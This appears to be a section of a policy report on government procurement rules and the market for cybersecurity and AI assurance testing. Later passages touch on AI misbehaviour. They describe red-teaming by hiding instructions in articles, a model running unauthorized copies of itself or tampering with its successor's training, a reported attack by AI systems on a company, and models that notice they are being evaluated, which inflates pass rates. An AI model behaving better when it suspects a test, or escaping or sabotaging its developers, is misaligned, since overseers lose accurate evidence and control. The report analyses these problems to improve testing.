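CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, shows how quickly a purchasing rule can create an assurance industry and then take away its expected customers. Since 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information have had to follow standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but for years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a 2022 inspector general's review of 10 research contractors found all of them violating the standards.

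CMMC has three levels:

- At Level 1, companies assess themselves against 15 basic requirements every year.
- At Level 2, companies must meet 110 requirements. Those with defense-related sensitive information need an accredited outside assessment every three years, while some others can assess themselves.
- At Level 3, companies with the most critical information must meet 24 more requirements, and the government does the assessment.

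The program took years to reach contracts. The Pentagon launched it in 2020, announced a simpler version in 2021 after companies complained about the cost, and finalized the program rule in 2024. Contracts began to require self-assessments on November 10, 2025, and widespread outside assessments were due a year later.

Assessment firms began entering the market before that date. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports 92 authorized firms, 633 certified assessors and 46 approved training providers by December 2025. By June 2026 there were 105 firms, and contractors held about 1,600 Level 2 certificates, according to remarks by the head of the accreditation body reported by the security vendor PreVeil (2026).

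The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, including staff time and preparation. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessment firm. At that price, the 1,600 certificates would have brought in about $50 million, or less than $500,000 per firm. The Pentagon once expected 78,085 vendors to need an outside assessment. If each paid $31,000 every three years, the industry would earn about $800 million a year. That prospect probably explains why so many firms entered early.

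Fixing weak security costs much more than checking it. The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates that total costs can reach $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment, of which the assessor's $31,000 would be about 5%. The estimate is still $388,600 for a firm that assesses itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), so dropping the outside assessment would leave about two-thirds of the cost. Contractors should already have paid for much of this work, since the underlying security requirements are years old.

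On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the move to outside assessments and removed the requirement for them from active solicitations. Officials worried about losing small suppliers. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) put the estimated cost of compliance for small businesses at more than $7 billion. The Pentagon also cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to MeriTalk (2026).

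Companies in the industry disagreed about the shortage. *CMMC Bottleneck*, from the compliance company ISI Defense, reported that assessors completed 125 certifications in February but had capacity for 1,496, and attributed the gap to contractors not being ready. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* (2026) also found capacity growing faster than demand. Both companies sell compliance services, so they had reason to defend the program.

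Even if assessors were idle in February, there could still have been too few of them to meet the full requirement. Certifying 78,085 companies every three years would take about 2,170 assessments a month, 45% more than the capacity ISI reported. But the Pentagon had planned to phase in the requirement, and assessment firms could have hired more people if they trusted the schedule.

The main contractors made the backlash worse by applying the rule too broadly. Many required Level 2 from small subcontractors that didn't handle sensitive information, in case the work later required sharing some. This brought assessors more potential customers, but it also gave thousands of small firms a reason to oppose the program. An AI testing requirement could provoke similar opposition if contractors demanded expensive red-teaming from every supplier that used a chatbot.

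GAO had warned in March that frequent waivers could undermine the program. The suspension went further and excused every contractor from the new outside assessments at once. Contractors still have to assess themselves, and the government does some spot checks. Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that in August contractors doubted the accuracy of their own scores, even as those scores reached a record high.

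A Pentagon task force is deciding what should come next. It received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. The task force's mandate includes finding replacements for costly outside assessments, so assessors can't count on the old market returning.

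CSIS expects CMMC to return in some form and suggests 10-year loans to help small firms pay the initial costs, which would make the program easier to defend. Uncertainty about CMMC's future also affects the Pentagon's planned AI security rules, which are supposed to build on CMMC where feasible.

### Software security attestations

The government has also tried a much cheaper requirement. In September 2022, OMB told agencies to get signed statements from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. A standard form followed in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, less than two years after the form was released.

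OMB complained that the policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and kept agencies from developing tailored requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Steve Lipner, who wrote the history of the Orange Book and now heads the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden, writing in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* (2026) that companies with mature security programs would almost certainly meet the standard already. His view is more convincing because industry groups rarely defend paperwork, though small vendors may have found the form harder.

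If Lipner is right, the form created little new assurance work, because good vendors could sign it without doing much more. It may have helped agencies identify vendors that couldn't sign. But like the subcontractor attestations under GSA's AI clause, a signed form was weak evidence of what a company actually did.

Agencies can now write their own software security requirements, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). An ambitious agency could ask for actual tests, which would create more demand for assurance than the old form did. But vendors may face slightly different paperwork for every customer.

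The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to put the form into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). The requirement therefore rested on memoranda that OMB could cancel in a day. OMB's AI testing requirements rest on memoranda too.

### Whether certified products were safer

Counting certificates is easier than finding out whether they prevented harm. In one study, 121 LEED buildings used 25–30% less energy than the national average for comparable buildings. But their owners had volunteered the data, and owners of wasteful buildings may have been less willing to take part. Simcoe and Toffel didn't measure environmental results, and they note that LEED scores depend more on design features than on energy use.

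The evidence is thinner in computer security. Windows 2000 passed a Common Criteria evaluation in October 2002, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through unpatched copies. This shows that a certified product can still have a serious flaw, but not that the evaluation was useless, since Windows might have been less secure without it.

The Pentagon's audits show that contractors' self-assessments were unreliable, but not that certified contractors suffer fewer breaches. A good test would compare breaches at certified companies with those at similar companies that only assessed themselves, and account for careful companies being more likely to get certified early. The Pentagon could make the comparison fairer by randomly selecting companies for free outside assessments while the requirement is suspended.

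Agencies that buy AI could learn more by starting to measure errors before they require outside testing. They could have outside firms test a random half of the chatbots they buy, use ordinary checks for the rest, and count serious errors in both groups. Detecting a difference in rare failures would take many purchases, but a difference in common ones, such as wrong answers about benefits, would show up sooner.

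### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

A company that needs a CMMC certificate chooses and pays its own assessor, so an assessor known for being strict may lose customers to an easier one. Many assessors also earn money from mock assessments and advice, according to ISI Defense. Assessors that want more of that work have another reason to keep their clients happy.

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories instead had auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and subject to checks on their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the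 factories cut their pollution.

Accreditation helps, but assessors still need supervision. The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) recommended that the CMMC accreditation body verify the employment status of certified assessors and quality control leads at firms it had already authorized. The Pentagon's contract with the accreditation body pays it nothing, so the body has to find funding elsewhere.

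That body, the Cyber AB, told the Pentagon's task force that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Pentagon's experience with self-assessment supports part of the argument.

An agency buying AI could avoid much of the conflict of interest by choosing the tester itself and adding the fee to the contract price. For a shared contract, GSA could collect a small fee from each vendor and assign testers at random. Vendors would lose some control over scheduling and confidential information, so the contract would need clear limits on what testers could see and publish. The government could also repeat a few tests to catch careless or lenient testers.

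### Five conditions for a lasting market

The next table compares these programs on five features that make it easier for assurance firms to find and keep customers.

| Condition | Earlier requirements | AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable test standard | NIST requirements gave CMMC a stable basis. The Orange Book changed little but suited standalone computers better than networks | No universal tests, and GSA's clause doesn't name one |
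| Firm deadline | The C2 deadline had little force. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's main deadline four months early | Several agencies ran late in April with no reported shutdowns. Section 1513 has no deadline for vendor rules |
| Few waivers | A contract that required a CMMC certificate couldn't go to a company without one. Many systems escaped the C2 mandate | Agencies grant few waivers but can decide that a system isn't high-impact |
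| Accredited assessors | FedRAMP, CMMC and the Common Criteria use them. Software producers signed their own attestations | Federal AI rules don't require them. Britain is working on professional certification |
| One assessment for many buyers | FedRAMP and CMMC assessments can support many contracts. A LEED certificate is useful to any tenant or buyer | Agencies can share results with each other, but contracts may restrict wider disclosure |

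In early 2026 CMMC did well on most of these points, but that didn't protect the assessment firms when the Pentagon dropped the deadline. For a firm deciding whether to hire AI testers, a credible date may matter more than a well-written standard, because the firm has to pay the testers while it waits for demand that might arrive in 2029.

The green building market was less fragile because private developers wanted certification too. AI assurance firms would be safer selling tests that banks and hospitals also want. Agencies can help by choosing tests with obvious commercial uses and letting vendors show the results to other customers.

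A stable standard is harder to write for AI than for buildings or networks, because vendors can train a model to pass last year's test questions. Agencies could instead standardize how testers choose questions, how much access they get and how they report errors, while the questions change with every new model.

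## How much governments have spent on AI testing, and how large the market is

The US government has agreements that could pay for outside AI testing, with combined ceilings of about $800 million. The orders and awards with a public price add up to about $16 million, and part of that money buys other things. There is no official total, but actual spending is probably higher than $16 million, because some contracts are classified and agencies also buy tests as part of larger contracts.

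### The agreement with 79 vendors

To make AI testing easy to buy, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's AI hub, asked companies in February 2021 to offer test and evaluation services under an agreement with a ceiling of more than $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*. Jane Pinelis, the center's testing chief, wanted to connect military offices with companies that already had useful technology, which she said took funding and a contract vehicle (an agreement through which offices can place orders).

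The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) had expected to sign 15 to 25 blanket purchase agreements for test and evaluation services, according to Edwards (2021), but it announced 79, including 44 with small businesses. The Pentagon then merged JAIC into its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) lists a total ceiling of $249,548,124 and an ordering period for agencies from January 2022 to January 26, 2027. Spread evenly over those five years, the ceiling comes to about $50 million a year, or $630,000 a year for each of the 79 vendors.

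Any federal agency can use the CDAO's blanket purchase agreement for AI testing without paying a fee. An agency can buy a finished testing tool, pay a company to build one, or have the company run the tests, according to Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*. The vendors listed in Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement* include Lockheed Martin, the accounting firm Ernst & Young, and specialists such as Edge Case Research. Many of them also build AI, so an agency would have to make sure it wasn't paying a company to test its own product.

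It is unclear whether any agency has ordered anything under the agreement. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)* showed $0 in total orders around April 2025, 65% of the way through the ordering period. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073* also showed $0 in orders under the agreement for Scale AI, which prepares training data and tests models.

These entries are not conclusive, because the underlying federal records can have gaps and HigherGov mistakenly lists the $15 million limit on a single order as the ceiling of the whole agreement. Classified orders might not appear, and agencies may have placed some orders since. But CDAO's own purchases also suggest that the agreement got little use. In early 2024 CDAO hired Scale to work on testing language models. Scale was already on CDAO's testing agreement, but its entry shows no orders, so CDAO probably bought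 the work some other way.

The ordering procedure may explain part of this. Suppose an Army office wants to spend $200,000 on testing a maintenance chatbot. It has to find the money in its own budget, estimate the cost, do market research and write a description of the work, then send the request to all 79 vendors and evaluate the offers. Adding a test to the chatbot vendor's contract would be much faster, though the results would be less independent.

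The bigger problem is probably that the agreement gave offices a way to buy tests but no reason or budget to do so. In the demand formula, making tests easier to buy has little effect if agencies rarely require them.

CDAO should be able to say how much agencies have ordered, because its guide directs agencies outside the office to report each order within five business days of awarding it. The guide also calls for CDAO to review the agreement for renewal in its final year, which ends in January. If CDAO published the total, assurance firms could judge whether a place on a renewed agreement is worth the cost of bidding.

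### Scale AI's contracts

The 2024 contract was for one year, and DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating* (2024) gives no price. Scale was to provide a framework that CDAO could use to test language models for military work, such as organizing the findings of reports that units write after an operation.

Language models are harder to grade than software that sorts cat and dog pictures, because a question can have many acceptable answers. A model might summarize the same report accurately in five ways, but differences in wording could lead an officer to different conclusions. Scale planned to have military staff help write questions and good answers, with several layers of review. It would keep these "holdout" questions separate from training data, run existing models on them, and record in a model card where each model worked well. CDAO also wanted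 the models to eventually alert officials if someone used them for tasks outside the tested area.

Much of the cost of creating test questions is experts' time. Testing another model with the same questions costs little, so a firm that builds a good set may earn most of its money at the start. It can earn more later if the customer pays to replace old questions and add new military tasks.

Scale has another small Pentagon award, called Project Ascend, from the Joint Interoperability Test Command, which tests whether military information systems work together. Govly's *Project Ascend OTA Contract Awarded to Scale AI, Inc* lists an award of $1,262,651 and a ceiling of $2,066,376. Federal Compass' *PROJECT ASCEND PROTOTYPE OTHER TRANSACTION AUTHORITY (OTA)* lists about $1 million in obligations and a ceiling of $1.3 million. The figures may differ because the two services copied the record at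 different times. Neither listing describes the work. Testing is a reasonable guess given the buyer's role, but a testing organization also buys other things.

Scale's largest agreement, a production agreement with CDAO, covers far more than testing. In May 2026 CDAO raised its ceiling from $100 million to $500 million. In *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, Harris (2026), who runs Scale's defense business, attributes the increase to demand that exceeded the original ceiling but doesn't give the value of the orders so far.

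A military unit can use the agreement to buy any Scale product, including labeled images for training drones, a planning assistant called Donovan, and a platform for adapting, testing and running generative models. There is no public breakdown of how much goes to testing. At the 3% used in the earlier hypothetical example, testing would account for $15 million of the full $500 million.

The agreement is also much easier to use than the one with 79 vendors. A unit sends its money to a central contracting office without holding a new competition, and CDAO pays for part of some work. This suggests testing may sell better as a feature of a larger product than as a separate service. But a company selling the whole platform has less reason to look for evidence that the customer shouldn't use it.

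### Project Linchpin

It is unclear how much the Army has spent on the testing contract for Project Linchpin, its shared AI infrastructure. More information is available about the small companies connected to the project.

According to *ACCELERATING THE ARMY’S AI STRATEGY* (Volkwine and Lusher, 2024), the Army's small-business research program put nearly $10 million in fiscal 2024 into five companies whose work matched Linchpin's needs. The program estimated that it would award $45 million for Linchpin the next year, out of $114 million for AI as a whole. The $45 million covered more than testing. For example, one of the companies the program worked with, Enveil, sells software for protecting privacy.

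The Army also ran a prize competition in 2024 on managing AI risk, testing AI, and analyzing the battlefield. About half of the 16 finalists offered some form of assurance, judging by their descriptions. The security firm Trail of Bits proposed software that lists an AI system's components and checks them for weaknesses. Credo AI offered a platform for managing AI risks and compliance, and R-DEX Systems offered a tool that detects when new data no longer resembles the training data. The competition had up to $603,000 in prizes, and companies could then apply for research contracts of up to $250,000 or $2 million.

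In January 2026 one finalist, Striveworks, announced that the Army had chosen it to provide AI testing under a research contract from this competition. Its software compares models on the same data and looks for conditions in which they fail. A commander could learn, for example, that the best model for spotting vehicles in daylight isn't the best at night. The company didn't give the contract's value, but the competition's rules cap that type of award at $2 million.

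About 22 months passed between the competition's launch and that announcement. A start-up with a monthly payroll of $150,000 would have spent $3.3 million in that time, more than the largest award, so companies like this need other customers or investors willing to wait.

These research awards are also more like grants than market demand, because the Army is paying to develop and adapt a product. They will have created lasting demand if Army programs later buy the product from their ordinary budgets. Striveworks has a good chance of getting such purchases, since its wider platform already supports Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new battlefield network. In October 2025 the Army was planning to rename Linchpin and fold it into that network, according to *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025). A general told Minadeo that the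 Army was unlikely to abandon the capability.

In another Linchpin contract, spending on testing is hard to separate from spending on the equipment it needs. In May 2025 the Army Research Laboratory gave QinetiQ US a five-year contract with a ceiling of $49.4 million and a first order worth $4.9 million, according to ASDNews' *QinetiQ US Awarded $49.4M IDIQ and $4.9M Task Order* (2025). Under the order, QinetiQ will improve its vehicle-mounted sensor kits, which collect images during training exercises, so that the Army can try out target-recognition models in realistic conditions. The order therefore covers testing, hardware, and data that developers can use to train models.

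| Agreement or program | Ceiling | Public figure for orders or awards | Pays for AI testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79-vendor agreement | $249.5 million | $0 as of about April 2025 | Yes |
| Scale AI production agreement | $500 million | None | Partly |
| QinetiQ sensor contract | $49.4 million | $4.9 million order | Partly |
| Scale AI, Project Ascend | $1.3 million or $2.1 million | About $1 million obligated | Unclear |
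| Linchpin small-business awards, fiscal 2024 | None | Nearly $10 million | Partly |
| Striveworks research award | Up to $2 million | None | Yes |
| Scale AI language-model testing, 2024 | None published | None | Yes |

The $16 million total comes from the QinetiQ order, Project Ascend and the small-business awards. It mixes obligations with the value of orders and awards, so it is only a rough guide. It is about a third of what CMMC assessors would have earned from their first 1,600 certificates at the Pentagon's estimated price.

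### Requests from the intelligence agencies

In February 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked companies how it should test AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) asked for ways to measure a system's reliability and explain the results to the leaders who approve its use. The agency was especially interested in automated tests that could run from development through everyday operation. It also wanted to reuse other agencies' work.

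A request for information has no money attached and doesn't commit an agency to buy anything. Companies answer at their own expense in the hope of influencing a later contract. The request is good evidence that the agency had a testing problem, but it is unclear whether the agency has since hired anyone to solve it.

A month later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to submit proposals by March 24 for a program called MYSTIC DEPOT. The agencies wanted an "evaluation harness", software that runs the same tests on different AI systems, and a set of benchmarks to run on it. The government plans to use the harness across many programs, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*.

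Suppose an intelligence agency wants to choose among three models for summarizing foreign news. The harness would connect to each model, give it the same articles, score the summaries and report the results in a single format. When a vendor released a new version, the harness would run the tests again and keep monitoring performance. It would have to work on ordinary and classified networks and on computers with no outside connection.

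The benchmarks need more human work. A company would have to ask analysts what makes a summary useful, divide the job into tasks it can score, choose the articles, and write scoring rules. It would also have to measure how well people do without AI, check that the scores reflect real usefulness, and keep the test up to date.

The solicitation also calls for "gaming resistance", so that vendors can't train their models just to pass the test. The agency could keep the articles secret and replace them regularly, which would also give benchmark companies repeat business.

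For security, the harness must support automated red-teaming. It would send the model malicious prompts and run known attack patterns, perhaps hiding an instruction in a news article to see whether the model obeys it. Software can repeat thousands of these attacks after every update at little cost. People are still more useful for some work, such as judging whether a strange answer would matter in a real operation.

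The harness must also simulate bad network connections and compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. Peck, a defense journalist, reported that the government wants to know whether the combination does better than either alone. Those comparisons could be the most expensive part, because analysts have to leave their normal work to participate. They are also among the most useful, because a model that writes excellent summaries may save no time if analysts have to check every sentence.

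More than eight months after the deadline, there is no public sign of an award, and the news reports on the solicitation give no budget. The government may have chosen a company without announcing it, but until it announces an award, MYSTIC DEPOT is evidence of interest rather than spending.

An award could concentrate the market, since one company's harness might replace many separate contracts. But according to Peck, the government wants a standard design that other tools can plug into. A small firm could then sell a single good test, such as one for translation errors, without building a whole platform for classified networks.

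### Public testing by GSA and NIST

In 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform that offered agencies chatbots, coding tools and a way to compare models at no cost. Agencies could try several models on their own work before buying one. For example, benefits staff could draft the same letters with two models and see which needed fewer corrections. USAi also gives agencies data on how employees use the tools.

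In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on measuring leading AI models. CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate performance and security on USAi, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The two organizations also plan guidelines for assessing AI before use and tools for measuring it afterward. GSA promised checklists for agencies to use in their own purchases, and said the work would lower costs and avoid duplicated effort.

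Without USAi's free shared test of chatbots, agencies would probably mostly have run informal trials or done no testing at all. There is little sign that they were buying such comparisons, and no orders are recorded under an agreement open to the whole government. If 15 agencies would each have paid $300,000 for a similar comparison, the free test could cost assurance firms up to $4.5 million in sales.

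Public testing could also create demand by giving agencies a specific test to require. GSA's contract clause for language models doesn't name a test, and VA staff told GAO they wanted standard contract terms. If CAISI published a good method for measuring wrong answers, a VA contracting officer could require it in a solicitation. Bidders could then estimate the cost, and several testing firms could compete to do the work. Many agencies could use the same method even if each needed its own test questions.

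USAi helps agencies compare general-purpose models, but it can't do all of this testing. VA also needs to know whether its benefits chatbot uses the right documents and whether its software for reading breast scans works on its patients. Private firms have more to offer in testing such specialized systems. These firms would benefit most if public bodies published methods, shared basic results, and left agencies money to test their own systems.

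The free offer was also temporary. Fifteen pilot agencies were using USAi and many more were waiting, according to GSA budget documents in GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026). GSA planned to start charging in fiscal 2027, which began in October. Agencies will then have to decide what the platform is worth to them, though a single fee for chatbots and evaluation won't show how much they would pay for evaluation alone.

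NIST started another public testing program in July 2026. The AI Technology Evaluation will grade models with data that is not available elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). It makes sense for the government to provide exclusive data, because it can be expensive to collect and a private tester might never recover the cost from a few customers.

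Some vendors may show a NIST score to buyers instead of paying for an independent test. That is fine when the buyer's use closely matches NIST's test. A city buying AI to sort emergency calls would still need to check it on local accents, street names and phone lines.

Federal research money shouldn't count as testing demand either. Agencies planned to spend $1.8 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2026, down from an estimated $2.3 billion the year before, according to GovWin IQ. The total includes work on AI security and resilience, as well as datasets and facilities for testing. Some of this spending will produce better tests, but it funds supply rather than demand. GovWin IQ doesn't give a separate figure for assurance.

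### Britain's count of assurance firms

The best-known market figures come from a 2024 UK government survey published by DSIT. It estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK, employing 12,572 people and contributing £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it). That is an average of 24 jobs and £1.9 million per firm.

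These numbers are far larger than anything in the US contract records, mainly because they measure value added across the industry, including work for banks, hospitals, foreign customers and AI developers as well as governments. The survey also defines the industry broadly, and only 84 of the 524 firms (16%) specialized in AI assurance. The rest mainly did something else, so the figures depend heavily on how much of their business counts as assurance. For example, if an AI developer sells a product with a monitoring feature, someone has to decide how many of its engineers work in assurance.

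Value added also differs from sales. A testing company that has £5 million in sales and spends £2 million on cloud computing and outside experts adds £3 million of value. Comparing that £3 million with the ceiling of a US contract would mix two different measures.

The survey can't show that purchasing rules caused the demand. It counts suppliers, and it would count an auditor the same way whether the client wanted to satisfy a government contract, reassure an insurer or avoid an embarrassing failure. A single count also can't show what changed after a rule took effect, and comparing two counts wouldn't separate the rule's effect from ordinary growth.

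Britain is evidence that assurance firms can find customers without much help from purchasing rules. Its general guidance doesn't require departments or their vendors to hire outside assessors, so a broad requirement can't explain the existence of the hundreds of firms the survey found. Public bodies may still be important customers for some of them, particularly in health and defense.

DSIT forecast that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035 if the UK dealt with obstacles to its growth. The market would have to grow about 18.5% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024 to reach that size. That rate is possible for an AI industry, but DSIT wants the industry to grow, so its forecast alone is not a sound basis for an assurance firm to borrow money.

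A better survey would ask assurance firms how much of their revenue comes from public bodies and how much from vendors that need evidence for a public contract. It could also ask those vendors what they would have bought without the requirement. Vendors don't always know what they would have done, but their answers would still be a better guide to the demand that procurement requirements add than another count of firms.

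### Other customers for testing

Company accounts don't show how much is spent on AI testing either. Large contractors on the Pentagon's testing agreement, such as Leidos and Northrop Grumman, report revenue for broad parts of their business, and AI testing is too small to appear separately. Most specialists are private companies that don't have to publish detailed accounts, and their announcements tend to name prominent customers but not what they paid. Scale's partners include General Motors, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DefenseScoop, but a partner may be buying training data instead of tests.

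Acquisitions provide some evidence of private demand. In September 2025 F5, a network and application security company, announced that it was paying $180 million for CalypsoAI, which sells software for testing and protecting AI models. That price is about 11 times the total value of all the US orders and awards with public prices. CalypsoAI had joined the Pentagon's 79-vendor agreement as a partner of the research contractor Noblis, according to Noblis' *Test & Evaluation (T&E) for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)*.

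The price reflects what F5 expected to earn later and the value of the staff and technology, so it doesn't measure current sales. F5 sells mostly to businesses and could offer CalypsoAI's software to thousands of existing customers. The deal also suggests that private money is going toward security. Businesses worry about attackers stealing data through a chatbot, and they already have security budgets, so a tool that blocks such attacks is probably easier to sell than an audit of whether the chatbot treats people fairly.

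Regulation may become a larger source of demand, but much of it is still to come, including the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI. Some vendors that could assess their own compliance will hire outside help anyway, because a mistake could mean a fine or losing access to the European market. There is no reliable count of how many have done so.

AI developers could easily outspend governments on testing. If Anthropic spent 0.1% of its annualized third-quarter revenue on outside testers, that would be $68 million a year, more than agencies would spend annually under the Pentagon's 79-vendor agreement if they used its whole ceiling. No comprehensive public figure exists for what the leading developers pay outside testers, and their own employees do much of their testing.

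Developers and agencies also want somewhat different tests. Anthropic needs to know whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and it may pay for that testing before any agency sees the model. Even if developers spent heavily on testing, VA still wouldn't know whether its finished chatbot gives veterans correct advice.

Private buyers are probably the most important customers for firms that sell ordinary software testing, monitoring and security, though the evidence is thin. A company that sold a monitoring tool to 500 businesses for $50,000 a year each would earn $25 million a year, more than all the publicly recorded US awards combined. It also wouldn't lose all its revenue if a government canceled a rule. The firms that depend most on government are likely those that test weapons or work with classified data, because few other customers need those services.

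Governments could measure their own share of the market fairly cheaply. Contracting officers could list outside testing as a separate item in large AI contracts, and OMB could add the tester's name and fee to its AI inventory. Because vendors might object to revealing prices, OMB could publish only totals by agency. These records would omit tests that vendors run with their own staff, but they would show whether agencies are paying for outside testing of the AI they buy.

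## Which kinds of safety work the requirements pay for

Government requirements pay mainly for data protection, cybersecurity and routine performance tests. No publicly known government contract requires interpretability research, alignment research, or tests for deception or hidden goals. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A test for deception might give a model a reason to lie and check whether it does. All three are relevant to severe risks, such as a capable system escaping its developer's control.

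| Type of work | What governments ask for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection and cybersecurity | Often required of vendors | GSA's clause makes vendors delete government data when a contract ends |
| Accuracy and reliability tests | Required for some uses, mostly of agencies | OMB makes agencies test high-impact AI before deployment |
| Political neutrality tests | Documents required, tests optional | OMB lets agencies ask vendors for bias evaluations of language models |
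| Red-teaming | Mostly optional | The MYSTIC DEPOT solicitation calls for automated red-teaming |
| Monitoring in use | Required of agencies for high-impact AI, encouraged for vendors | OMB makes agencies watch high-impact AI for adverse effects |
| Tests for deception or hidden goals | No known contract | None; outside evaluators do this at OpenAI under a voluntary agreement |
| Interpretability | No known contract | None; GSA asks only for summaries of what an AI agent did |
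| Alignment research | No known contract | None; developers and grants pay for it |

Classified contracts may require more. The gap is still odd, because hidden behavior was one of the Pentagon's own worries in its dispute with Anthropic.

Governments pay for some severe-risk testing through public institutes rather than through procurement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing leading models for two years on cyber attacks, help with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behavior, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). A public budget pays for that work whether or not any department buys the models.

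### Whether routine testing helps with severe risks

Routine assurance could still help indirectly, by paying for tools and people that severe-risk testing also needs. Some tools already serve both purposes. AISI has an evaluation toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it announced that it was open-sourcing parts of the research software behind its own tests. A firm could use the same software to test a chatbot on a thousand questions about benefits and a thousand situations designed to elicit deception. But no benefits contract pays for designing those situations, which is the hard part.

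Some evidence also suggests that people can move between the two kinds of work. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names Accenture, a consulting company that does a lot of ordinary government work, as one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. The others it names are the nonprofit METR and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

The access that agencies negotiate is less useful for severe risks. GSA's clause, for example, lets the government test the product it buys, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst failures could happen before there is a product. A misaligned model might start running unauthorized copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo says tests of a finished model could not have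 caught the causes of a recent attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they arose much earlier in development.

Developers seem to be getting used to outside testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But they did so under voluntary agreements with a nonprofit, so this isn't evidence that purchasing rules get developers used to outside testing.

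Routine assurance could also hinder harder safety work. Few people can design a good test for hidden goals in a model, and a rule that suddenly required thousands of AI assessments might draw some of them into checking documents. Vendors can also tune their models to known tests.

Evaluation tools can also help developers build more capable models. A developer can use a set of difficult, automatically scored tasks to measure what a model can do, but can also train on the tasks or use the results to find which skills need work. Interpretability work can also improve capabilities. OpenAI describes the job of Goodfire, a company that will study its models from the inside, as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Debugging a training run may make the model safer, more capable, or both.

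The tools and some of the staff used for routine safety work will probably carry over to work on severe risks. But an agency that wants evidence about whether a model has hidden goals will have to ask for it, and the tests for such goals are getting harder to interpret.

### Pass marks when a model suspects a test

In December 2026, AISI reported on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

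A contractual pass mark can become nearly meaningless if an AI agent behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a contract allows an agent to take a harmful action in at most 1% of test runs, and a tester does 1,000 runs. The agent suspects a test in 960 of them and takes no harmful action in those. In the other 40, it takes a harmful action twice, a rate of 5%. Its measured failure rate is 0.2%, so it passes. If it rarely suspects a test in real use, its failure rate there will be close to 5%, five times the limit.

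Counting only the 40 unsuspecting runs leaves too few to solve the problem. Even with no failures in those runs, the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 unsuspecting runs without a failure, which means about 7,500 runs in total if only 4% are unsuspecting. The model might also suspect a test without writing that down.

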